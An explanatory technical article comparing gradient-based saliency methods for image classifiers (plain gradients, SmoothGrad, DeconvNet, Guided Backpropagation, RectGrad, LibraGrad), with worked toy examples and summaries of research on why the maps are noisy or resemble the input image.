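# Rectified and integrated gradients: what they correct in plain gradient saliency maps and what they leave unresolved

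## What does a plain gradient saliency map show, and why is it often noisy?

A saliency map is an image that marks which pixels of a photograph count most towards an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind colours each pixel by the gradient, which measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to a tiny change in that pixel. Plain gradient maps are quick to compute, but they often have bright specks far from the object, and they can be dark over parts of the image that affected the decision. Researchers designed two groups of methods to reduce these problems. Rectified methods (DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and Rectified Gradient) block part of the signal that travels back through the network during the gradient calculation. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at points between a reference image, often a black one, and the actual image.

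### From pixels to a class score and back

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and computes a score, or logit, for each class. A final softmax step turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network computes the scores by passing the pixel values through its layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies an activation function to each result. The most common activation function is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets the rest to zero.

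The gradient of a class score is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each pixel value. A derivative of 2 means raising the pixel value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. One backward pass computes all the derivatives, working from the score back to the pixels and multiplying by the weights along the way. At each ReLU, the gradient passes unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero otherwise.

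Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, displayed this gradient as an image. They reasoned that if the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies that function's weights. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, so they kept the largest absolute value of the three, which gives one brightness per pixel and discards the sign. They used the score before the softmax because, as they explained for another technique in the same paper, a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

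They also tested whether the maps locate objects. They took the brightest 5 per cent of pixels in each map as a first guess at the object and the dimmest 30 per cent as background, let a colour-based segmentation program fill in the rest, and drew a box around the result. This method, which used only image labels for training, had an error of 46.4 per cent in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The winning system, which was not limited to image labels, had an error of 29.9 per cent. The maps therefore carry information about where the object is, but the error rate does not measure the raw maps alone, because the segmentation program also helped to locate the object.

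### A small change and a contribution

A made-up score with three inputs shows what the gradient leaves out:

S = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₃)

At the input (1, 0.5, 0.2), the first ReLU receives 0.5 and the second receives 0.2, so S = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Both ReLUs are active, so the backward pass goes through both.

| Input | Value | Gradient | Gradient × Input | Fall in S if the input drops to 0 |
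|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| x₃ | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The gradient column shows how a small change to each input would affect the score. It doesn't account for how large the inputs are or how the score came to be 0.8. What each input contributed to the 0.8 is a separate question, and an answer to it is called an attribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that the score alone cannot determine the attributions, because there is one prediction and as many unknown contributions as features, so infinitely many answers fit. Researchers therefore add requirements. One of them, completeness, is that the attributions must add up to the score, or to the difference between the scores at the input and at some reference input.

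Gradient × Input, the attribution method that takes the least computation, multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as Integrated Gradients with a single step and an all-zero reference. It is exact for a linear score without a bias, because the products are the terms of the sum. Here the products add up to 2.8, but S is 0.8. Near this input, S equals 2x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ − 2, and the −2 comes from the bias inside the first ReLU, so no pixel's product includes it. The same gap can occur in any ReLU network with biases.

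The last column gives yet another ranking. Gradient × Input scores x₁ twice as high as x₂, but removing either one lowers the output by the same 1.0, because it switches off the first ReLU. A reader who takes a gradient map for a list of contributions will therefore misread it, and the usual explanations encourage this mistake. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) first correctly defines a bright pixel as one where a small change would most change the prediction, but then calls it a pixel the network is "looking at".

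*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes side effects of multiplying the gradient by the image. If black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background is never highlighted, however much the score depends on it. An edge in the photograph can also produce an edge in the map where the gradient has none, so some of the map's sharpness may come from the photograph.

### Three explanations of the noise

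Gradient maps of ordinary networks look grainy, and their bright pixels match the object only loosely. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, gathered three explanations then in circulation and objected that nobody had rigorously verified any of them, although a string of new methods already relied on them. (Their own explanation, that irrelevant features get through the ReLUs, is the basis of Rectified Gradient.)

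The map may look noisy because the score really does depend on pixels scattered across the image. Kim and colleagues tried to refute this explanation with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on images whose upper left corner was covered with a 10 × 10 patch of random values, so that the patch held no information about the class. Test accuracy hardly changed, yet the gradient maps were nonzero on the patch. They concluded that gradient maps can misrepresent which pixels matter, but granted that some noise may lie on relevant features.

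I̶t̶ seems to

 prove less than that word suggests. A nonzero derivative on the patch means that the score really does move when those pixels change, because training had not driven their influence to zero. The pixels are irrelevant to the task, but the network's output still depends on them.

There is also evidence that noisy gradients describe the network correctly. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier by repeatedly nudging its input pixels in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. The attack used the gradient of the training loss, which comes from the same kind of backward pass as a saliency map. Accuracy fell from 90.9 to 4.8 per cent, which would be unlikely if the gradients were meaningless.

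However, the attack recomputes the gradient at every step, which matters because Smilkov and colleagues favour the explanation that the gradient may be correct at one point but quite different very close by. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so the gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border. In the example above, with x₂ at 0.5, moving x₁ from 0.49 to 0.51 changes S by only 0.02, but the derivatives for x₁ and x₂ jump from 0 to 2. To look for such jumps in a real classifier, Smilkov and colleagues moved from one image to another that looks identical to the human eye and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The derivatives varied widely, although the network classified every image on the path correctly.

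In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) offer a theory of why gradients vary so fast. In their model of a freshly initialised ReLU network, half the units in a layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. The gradient is a sum over paths of active units, so each further layer halves the share of paths that two inputs have in common. After L layers the correlation between their gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 at ten layers, and the gradient as a function of the input resembles white noise. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, greatly slow this decay.

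*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, still attributes noisy maps to shattered gradients. This inference needs more support than it usually gets, because Balduzzi and colleagues analysed networks before training and expected shattering to lessen during training. They also measured how gradients relate across different inputs, whereas the noise in a saliency map is variation between neighbouring pixels of one input.

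The remaining possible cause of the noise is saturation. A feature may have raised the score a great deal, but if the score has since levelled off, the feature's gradient is close to zero. This explains well why some important regions stay dark, but it is less clear why saturation would scatter bright dots over the background. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measure the grain of a map by its expected frequency, which is higher for grainier maps. On a small ReLU network, plain gradients scored 0.390 and Integrated Gradients, a method designed to deal with saturation, scored 0.396. On ResNet50, a standard larger network, plain gradients scored 0.263 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.253. If saturation were the main source of the grain, Integrated Gradients should have removed more of it, though its multiplication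 by the image may put some detail back.

### SmoothGrad

If the gradient jumps about, an average over the neighbourhood should be more informative than its value at one point. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes the gradient map of every copy and takes the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise), with the noise drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

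In the three-input example, at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, small noise puts about half the copies on each side of the border, so the average derivative for x₁ and x₂ is near 1 instead of 0 or 2. For photographs, "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies.

They inspected 200 images by eye and found the averaged maps more coherent than those of plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They had no quantitative test because there was no correct map to compare against. They present their explanation of the noise as a conjecture and say the averaging might work for some other reason, such as random noise affecting different textures differently.

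*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the average of signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score at each image is the mean of the original scores over noisy copies. The smoother map therefore explains this smoothed model, which can differ from the classifier. Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the difference by how far a method shifts the expected frequency away from that of the plain gradient. On their small ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.286. Whether the lost 0.104 was clutter or part of the network's behaviour depends on which explanation of the noise is right. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), SmoothGrad can also add clutter, because some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range. The paper puts the resulting share of noise as high as 12.62 per cent.

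### Is the method or the network at fault?

Mehrpanah and colleagues kept the plain gradient but changed the network, replacing ReLU with a rounded version that has no sharp corner. The expected frequency of the gradient map fell from 0.390 to 0.202, a larger drop than SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU network. Applying SmoothGrad to the rounded network lowered it only slightly further, to 0.196. They conclude that the noise reflects the network's dependence on fine detail, which the sharp corners of ReLU encourage. Network depth had little effect on the rate at which fine detail tails off in their maps. This is some evidence against shattering as the main cause, since shattering worsens with depth.

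Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, trace much of the noise to max-pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. In the backward pass, the position of that value receives the whole signal and the rest of the block gets zero, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. The fine-grained part of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step in ResNet50, even in an untrained copy, so learning cannot be the whole cause. Muzellec and colleagues regard this part as an artefact. After filtering it out, they could still predict the score's response to small perturbations almost as well as with the full gradient. But a filtered gradient cannot predict the response to fine-grained perturbations, such as those used by an attack that follows the sign of a noisy gradient.

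Part of the noise also comes from the method itself, because differentiation magnifies rapid variation. Adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a score changes it by at most 0.01, but changes its derivative by as much as 10 in either direction. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) finds this bias toward rapid variation across gradient-based methods, and shows that the choice of noise level in SmoothGrad can lead to inconsistent explanations.

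The best-known networks with clean gradients are those trained on adversarial examples, which are images slightly altered to make a classifier fail. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, report that the gradient maps of ordinary networks barely relate to the image, while those of networks robust to such alterations show its structures. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) cites similar findings for networks whose training penalises large gradients or caps how fast the output can change. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) warns that much of this evidence comes from visual inspection of the maps.

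In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical reason why adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser. If an attacker can shift each pixel by at most ε, the most damaging shift changes a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against that attacker therefore works like a penalty on the sum of absolute derivatives, which tends to push many of them to zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for a close relative of standard adversarial training, in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, as data and width grow to infinity and ε shrinks to zero. In their experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarial training also gave sparser gradients, and a small ε did so with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training. Sparsity did not increase when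 the attack was constrained by its overall (Euclidean) size instead of pixel by pixel.

The formula for the map is the same in every case, so the network must account for much of the noise. But a sparse map partly reflects the kind of attack that the training guarded against, and does not necessarily mean that the network classifies images in a way people would find sensible. Bhusal and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the gradient map's Gini index, which measures how concentrated the map is on a few pixels, from 0.49 to 0.68. It also made the maps steadier when the researchers added noise to the image. But accuracy on clean images fell from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent, and the maps became less stable relative to the output, so a map could change even when the scores barely did. A robust network is also a different classifier, so its cleaner map does not explain the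 ordinary network.

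## How do rectified methods change the backward pass?

Rectified methods change only the backward pass, mostly at the ReLUs. The classifier and its scores stay the same, whereas adversarial training cleans up gradient maps by producing a different classifier. A rectified map is generally no longer the gradient of the class score, but it is as quick to compute as the gradient because both take a single backward pass.

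### The rule at each ReLU

In the forward pass, a ReLU outputs an activation a, which is zero or positive. In the backward pass, it receives a signal R from the layers above. For plain gradients, R is the derivative of the class score with respect to a. The ReLU either passes R down unchanged or replaces it with zero, and the methods differ in the condition for passing it. The last four columns of the table show the outgoing signal in four made-up cases, with RectGrad's threshold τ set to 1.

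| Method | R passes if | a = 2, R = 3 | a = 2, R = −3 | a = 0, R = 3 | a = 0.1, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | a > 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| DeconvNet | R > 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | a > 0 and R > 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| RectGrad | a·R > τ | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used DeconvNet to show which pattern in an image had activated a particular unit inside a network. They set every other activation in that unit's layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse, down to the pixels. At max-pooling layers, they put the signal back where each block's largest value had been in the forward pass. They also applied a ReLU to the signal at every layer, reasoning that activations are never negative, so a reconstruction of them should not be either. This reasoning applies to reconstructing activations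 and does not imply that negative signals are unimportant to a class score.

Simonyan and colleagues linked DeconvNet to the gradient in the paper that introduced gradient maps. The two methods differ mainly in how they handle ReLUs. For the earlier three-input score, S = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₃), the plain gradient at (1, 0.5, 0.2) is (2, 2, −1). DeconvNet gives (2, 2, 0) because it blocks the signal of −1 on its way to x₃. If x₁ drops to 0.4, the ReLU for x₁ and x₂ switches off and the plain gradient becomes (0, 0, −1), but DeconvNet still gives (2, 2, 0). Whether DeconvNet passes a signal through a ReLU depends only on the signal from above, so in a ReLU network without max-pooling, the image can affect the overall brightness of a DeconvNet map but not its pattern.

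Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) ran into this problem in *Striving for Simplicity* because their network shrinks the image with convolutions instead of max-pooling. DeconvNet produced no sharp, recognisable image structure for the network's higher layers. They therefore passed the signal back through a ReLU only when both a > 0 and R > 0, and named the method Guided Backpropagation. The map now depends on the image through the pattern of active ReLUs, as DeconvNet's map had through the recorded max-pooling positions. In the three-input example, Guided Backpropagation gives (2, 2, 0) when x₁ is 1 and (0, 0, 0) when x₁ is 0.4.

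To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues put max-pooling into the trained network. Guided Backpropagation worked equally well with and without the recorded positions. It also gave cleaner pictures than DeconvNet on another network that had max-pooling from the start. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps on two example photographs. In both papers, the evidence for the method is how the pictures look.

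### How RectGrad uses a threshold

Kim and colleagues replaced the two yes-or-no conditions with a graded one. RectGrad multiplies a unit's activation by the signal it receives and passes the signal only if the product exceeds the threshold τ. They use this product to measure the unit's importance because it would be exactly what the unit adds to the score if the rest of the network were linear.

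A fixed τ could block every signal in some layer, so RectGrad sets τ separately in each layer, at the q-th percentile of that layer's importance scores. With q = 98, only about 2 per cent of the units in a layer can pass their signal on, whatever the image. When the signal reaches the pixels, RectGrad multiplies it by the pixel values and sets negative products to zero.

With τ = 0, the condition becomes a·R > 0. Because activations are never negative, this holds only when a > 0 and R > 0, which is the condition for Guided Backpropagation. RectGrad with τ = 0 is therefore Guided Backpropagation × Input with the negative values removed. If a tiny positive number is added to every activation, all activations are positive and only the condition R > 0 remains, which gives DeconvNet × Input, also with the negative values removed.

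### Do irrelevant features cause the noise?

The threshold follows from Kim and colleagues' explanation of noisy maps. In a ReLU network, a pixel can have a nonzero gradient only if a path through active units in every layer connects it to the score. They argue that ordinary networks don't filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass. Background features activate ReLUs much as object features do, so their gradients remain in the backward pass.

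These gradients may also grow. The backward pass multiplies the signal by weights at every layer, and Kim and colleagues say that noise increases exponentially on the way to the input. They illustrate this with maps from the intermediate layers of Inception V4, a network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. Irrelevant regions could have relatively small gradients in the higher layers but large ones at the pixels. Removing weak pixels from the finished map would then miss these regions, whereas RectGrad removes weak signals before they build up. However, repeated multiplication can also enlarge the signal from the object. Accumulation explains the noise only if the irrelevant signals grow faster, and a few pictures of layer averages are weak evidence that they do.

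Kim and colleagues' main evidence is the CIFAR-10 experiment with the random corner patch, on which plain gradient maps were nonzero. Test accuracy was 73.1 per cent with the patch and 74.6 per cent without it. They summed each method's absolute attribution inside the patch. RectGrad with a smoother treatment of max-pooling assigned the patch the least. Standard RectGrad and DeepLIFT, which passes back differences between the activations for the image and those for a reference input, also assigned it little. The other methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, assigned it non-trivial amounts.

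A low total for the patch is a success only if the patch should have received nothing, but the score does respond to it. Every image in this comparison had the same patch, so training did nothing to make the network ignore changes in its pixels. RectGrad leaves out most of this sensitivity, which makes it useful for finding what supports the classification but not what could alter it.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) reports a similar experiment with more than one kind of network. It uses images made of two blocks, one with a handwritten digit and one with an uninformative square. The gradients of ordinary networks consistently highlighted both blocks, while those of networks trained to resist small alterations to the image highlighted only the digit. Since only the network differed, the result suggests that the irrelevant highlighting comes from the classifier,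 which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' view that ordinary networks keep irrelevant features.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether background features matter less to the decision. They outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class. They then blocked activations inside the network in random order, either on the object or on the background, and measured the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score, averaged over 50 random orders. Blocking object activations reduced this gap more than blocking background activations did.

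The explanation also requires that background features activate about as often as object features, but the evidence for this is thin. Kim and colleagues compared the activations by eye for a handful of images, saw no significant difference, and left a quantitative measurement to future work. Background and object features are also less distinct inside the network. In the last convolutional layer of their CIFAR-10 network, each unit receives input from a 14 × 14 pixel region of a 32 × 32 image, so a unit located on the background may be responding to the edge of the object.

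In Kim and colleagues' comparison, RectGrad also assigned the least attribution to the background, produced the smoothest maps, and performed best in the removal tests. The first two results follow almost directly from the method's design, because a threshold in every layer removes weak signals wherever they are. Kim and colleagues tried to account for this by also thresholding the other methods' finished maps, which made them about as sparse as RectGrad's.

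### What is lost by keeping only positive contributions?

To justify the use of a·R, Kim and colleagues work through a small linear example:

f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ + b, with activations (3, 2, 1, 0)

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| a₂ | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| a₃ | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| a₄ | 0 | 1000 | 0 |

Suppose the threshold lets only one unit through. A threshold on the activation alone keeps a₁, although a₂ adds more to f. A threshold on the gradient alone keeps a₄, which is inactive and so adds nothing to f. A threshold on the absolute value of the product keeps a₃. RectGrad uses the signed product and keeps a₂.

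The argument against using the activation or the gradient alone is convincing, because neither measures what a unit adds. The choice between a₂ and a₃ depends on what the map is for. Without the constant b, f is −77. Removing a₂ would lower it to −97, while removing a₃ would raise it to 23, so a₃ has a far larger effect. Kim and colleagues prefer a₂ because a classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the important units should be those that raise the score. This makes sense if the reader wants to know what favoured the chosen class. But if the reader wants to know why the class nearly lost to another, or why the network rejected it, a₃ is most of the explanation, and RectGrad leaves it out.

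They also tried a compromise that used the signed product in the last layer and the absolute product in all lower layers. In their sample images, the maps often missed the object's distinctive features or highlighted the background. They take this as support for the signed product, though the evidence is only a small set of images.

DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation cannot identify negative influences on the output, which Wang and colleagues call a clear drawback. RectGrad shares this drawback whenever τ is zero or higher, because units then never pass on negative signals.

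These methods also lose some evidence in favour of the class. For example, the score S = −ReLU(1 − x) has a plain gradient of +1 at x = 0.5, and raising x to 1 raises S from −0.5 to 0. Here x supports the class by switching off a unit that counts against it. But that unit has an activation of 0.5 and receives a signal of −1, so DeconvNet, Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad with τ = 0 all block the signal there, and x gets zero attribution. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) states that a pixel is prominent under Guided Backpropagation only if some path to the output has active units and positive derivatives all the way. A path with two negative derivatives in a row can have a positive overall effect, but it doesn't meet this condition. Even a path that does meet it can be blocked if other paths make the total signal at one of its units negative.

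How much this matters in a real classifier depends on how often features work by suppressing other units. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) report in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* that passing back only positive gradients is destructive in both Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad, because the maps then no longer explain the prediction.

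RectGrad's final multiplication by the image hides relevant dark pixels, as it does with plain gradients. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) demonstrates this for dark areas of photographs and adds that rescaling the pixel values only moves the problem to another colour. Kim and colleagues scaled their CIFAR-10 images to a range from −1 to 1, so a pixel value halfway between the darkest and the brightest becomes 0 and gets no attribution, however strong the signal that reaches it. The 2020 paper proposes leaving out the multiplication, which has no part in the filtering inside the network.

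### The percentile, the image border and pooling

Kim and colleagues varied q on three ImageNet photographs of cabbage butterflies. At q = 0, the maps were incomprehensible. This may be because, under the RectGrad rule, the lowest importance score in a layer is usually negative, which makes τ negative, so even inactive units, with a score of 0, pass their signals on. The maps improved up to q = 20 and then barely changed until q = 80. Kim and colleagues suspect that they stayed similar because most activations in a ReLU network are zero. The percentile is then about zero across that whole range, and RectGrad gives almost the same map as Guided Backpropagation × Input.

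RectGrad becomes a distinct method in practice only at higher percentiles. Between the 80th and 90th percentiles, the maps showed the butterfly along with flowers or grass that may have helped the network. Above the 95th, they showed mainly the spots on its wings. Kim and colleagues used q = 98 for their visual comparisons. Because the user picks the percentile, a sparse map at q = 98 is not evidence that the classifier relied on only a few features. Comparing maps at several percentiles would at least show which regions disappear last.

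Kim and colleagues recommend two adjustments to the maps. One of them, the "padding trick", deals with false signals at the edge of the image. Convolutional layers usually surround their input with zeros to keep the output the same size. If zero is an unusual value for that layer, units along the border can have very high activations. RectGrad multiplies the signal by the activation, so these units easily exceed the threshold and the signal runs along the border. The padding trick sets the outermost ring of the signal to zero before it goes back through each padded convolution. This could make relevant features near the edge too faint, although they did not find it a significant problem. In any comparison that used the trick, a patch in the corner would also lose some of its signal to this mask, regardless of the threshold.

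The adjustment for max-pooling, called proportional redistribution, divides the signal among all the values in a block in proportion to their size, instead of sending it all to the largest. If the block contains 3, 1, 0 and 0 and the incoming signal is 8, the shares are 6, 2, 0 and 0 instead of 8, 0, 0 and 0. This makes the maps smoother, which fits the finding of Muzellec and colleagues that max-pooling causes much of the fine-grained noise. The version of RectGrad with the best result on the patch combined this change at the pooling layers with one at the ReLUs.

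### What happens in networks without ReLU?

Kim and colleagues say that thresholding by importance works with any architecture and activation function. The calculation is possible with all of them, but some of its properties depend on ReLU. Many vision transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that can output slightly negative values. If a unit has an activation of −0.1 and receives a signal of −3, the product is +0.3, so RectGrad with τ = 0 passes a negative signal that Guided Backpropagation would block, and the two methods are no longer equivalent. GELU also rarely outputs exactly zero, so there is little reason to expect the wide range of percentiles over which RectGrad's maps hardly change.

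In these networks, the activation function may also be the wrong place to intervene. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) starts from the fact that in a ReLU network, the inputs and biases, each multiplied by its gradient, add up to the score. In the three-input example, the inputs contribute 2.8 and the bias contributes −2, giving the score of 0.8. This holds because a ReLU network is linear, apart from its biases, close to any one image.

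Transformers also multiply and divide quantities that depend on the image, so gradient times input no longer sums to the output. For the product x₁·x₂ at (3, 2), the gradient is (2, 3), and gradient times input sums to 6 + 6 = 12, twice the output. For the quotient x₁/x₂ at (6, 2), the gradient is (0.5, −1.5), and the sum is 3 − 3 = 0, although the output is 3. Transformers divide in LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations barely changes the result, so gradient times input sums to almost zero there too.

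LibraGrad keeps the forward pass and repairs the sum by treating some quantities as constants in the backward pass:

- In LayerNorm, the standard deviation is a constant.
- In attention, where each patch receives a weighted average of values from all the patches, the weights are constants and the signal goes back only through the values.
- GELU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, and this factor is a constant.
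- Where a network multiplies two branches computed from the same input, each branch gets half the signal.

With these rules, inputs and biases together accounted for the whole score in all seven transformers that Mehri and colleagues tested. Without the rules, the average error was 11.0. They also ran a deletion test, which hides the features with the highest attributions first and gives a higher score the more accuracy falls. LibraGrad raised Gradient × Input's average score across the seven models from 30.7 to 45.1, compared with 32.1 for Integrated Gradients and 25.4 for a random ranking.

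LibraGrad's overall gains are large and occur across many methods and models, but the paper's tables contain exceptions to the improvement it describes as universal. One is GradCAM+, which combines a network's internal activations with their gradients. On the transformer DeiT3, LibraGrad lowered GradCAM+'s score for matching object outlines from 60.3 to 46.7.

Mehri and colleagues removed the repairs one at a time on the EVA2-S model to find out which mattered most. They used FullGrad+, which adds up attributions from every layer of the network. Its deletion score with all the repairs was 71.7.

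| Repairs in use | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| All | 71.7 |
| All except the activation function | 71.6 |
| All except attention | 65.2 |
| All except LayerNorm | 49.9 |
| None | 48.0 |

LibraGrad's repair to LayerNorm made the most difference, while its repair to the activation function, where rectified methods mainly intervene, made almost none. These figures come from one model and measure only LibraGrad's repairs, so blocking negative signals could still change the maps. But they do suggest that adapting a ReLU rule to GELU would leave the larger distortions in place.

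Like the rectified methods, LibraGrad produces its map from an altered backward pass. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, warn that such maps need careful interpretation. Preserving the correct total is an advantage over discarding signals, but it doesn't determine how to divide that total. Mehri and colleagues prove that for a product of two branches, any two shares that add up to one preserve the sum, so 0.9 and 0.1 would work as well as two halves. LibraGrad also treats the attention weights as constants, so if a patch affects the score mainly by changing how much weight other patches receive, the map leaves that effect out.

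## Why do rectified maps tend to resemble the input image?

Maps from Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet often look like line drawings of the photograph. This may be because the classifier relies on those outlines, but blocking negative signals might also reproduce the image regardless of what the classifier relies on. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the blocking is responsible. In VGG-16, a standard classifier, they found that both kinds of map stayed almost the same whichever class was being explained, while the plain gradient map changed greatly. The usual justification for gradient maps, that the network is roughly linear near the input image, can't explain this difference, because a linear model has no ReLUs and all three methods would give the same map.

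### Recovering an image from random weights

Nie and colleagues start with a network that has learned nothing. Its single hidden layer applies a set of filters to every small patch of the image. Each filter multiplies the pixels of the patch by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a ReLU. The class score is a weighted sum of the results:

S = Σ Vᵢⱼ · ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is a patch, wᵢ is a filter, and Vᵢⱼ is the output weight for that filter at that patch. All the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero, so a map of them would look like noise.

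In the backward pass, a patch receives a sum of filters, each multiplied by its output weight. The methods differ in which filters they include. In a made-up example, the patch has two pixels with values (2, 1), and eight filters point in evenly spaced directions. The output weights for class A alternate between +1 and −1, and those for class B have the opposite signs.

| Filter | Filter times patch | ReLU | Weight for class A | Weight for class B |
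|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.0 | active | +1 | −1 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 2.1 | active | −1 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.0 | active | +1 | −1 |
| (−0.7, 0.7) | −0.7 | inactive | −1 | +1 |
| (−1, 0) | −2.0 | inactive | +1 | −1 |
| (−0.7, −0.7) | −2.1 | inactive | −1 | +1 |
| (0, −1) | −1.0 | inactive | +1 | −1 |
| (0.7, −0.7) | 0.7 | active | −1 | +1 |

A ReLU is active only if its filter has a positive dot product with the patch. The four active filters add up to (2.4, 1.0), which points in almost the same direction as the patch, so that direction can be roughly recovered from which units are active.

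| Method | Filters in the sum | Map for class A | Map for class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Active, either sign | (−0.4, 1.0) | (0.4, −1.0) |
| Guided Backpropagation | Active, positive weight | (1.0, 1.0) | (1.4, 0) |
| DeconvNet | Positive weight, active or not | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The plain gradient subtracts half of the active filters from the other half, which cancels most of the copy of the patch and gives the two classes opposite maps. Guided Backpropagation subtracts nothing, so both of its maps point roughly towards the patch. With many random filters, both would approach the direction of (2, 1). DeconvNet also includes filters that point away from the patch, and in this example they cancel the other filters completely.

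Nie and colleagues prove the general version for a large number of filters. The active filters point, on average, in the direction of the patch, and the positive output weights have a positive average, so Guided Backpropagation reproduces each patch. Together, these copies form the image, whichever class the user chose. The output weights average zero for plain gradients, and the filters average zero for DeconvNet, so both methods produce approximately Gaussian noise.

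They thank Leon Sixt for pointing out an error in the proof for Guided Backpropagation, but they don't describe the error. The current proof still assumes that all patches have the same length, √(sum of squared pixel values), which isn't true of photographs. Each copy is divided by the length of its patch, so an evenly bright patch (0.9, 0.9) and an evenly dark patch (0.1, 0.1) would both come out as (0.71, 0.71). The map should therefore keep the pattern within each patch but lose much of the difference in brightness between patches.

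### Small filters, max-pooling and depth

The copy is accurate only if there are enough filters for the parts of them perpendicular to the input to cancel. The number required grows with the number of inputs per filter. For a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image, which has 27 inputs, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, so by the same estimate a layer of such units would need thousands of times as many.

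They tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, Guided Backpropagation gave a recognisable cat, while plain gradients and DeconvNet gave noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three gave noise. They then shrank the photograph to 64 × 64 pixels and increased the hidden layer to 70,000 units, but the map was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. Blocking negative signals therefore produces a clear picture only when combined with small filters.

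DeconvNet also needs max-pooling. A pooling layer sends the signal back to the largest value in each block, which is usually positive and so belongs to an active unit. This largely restores the condition that DeconvNet drops at the ReLU, that the signal passes only through active units. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to the random network, DeconvNet's map changed from noise to a recognisable cat. This explains why DeconvNet had failed on the network without max-pooling that Springenberg and colleagues used. Pooling is an imperfect substitute for the dropped condition because a block may contain no active unit, or several of which only one gets the signal. Nie and colleagues think this may cause the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet maps.

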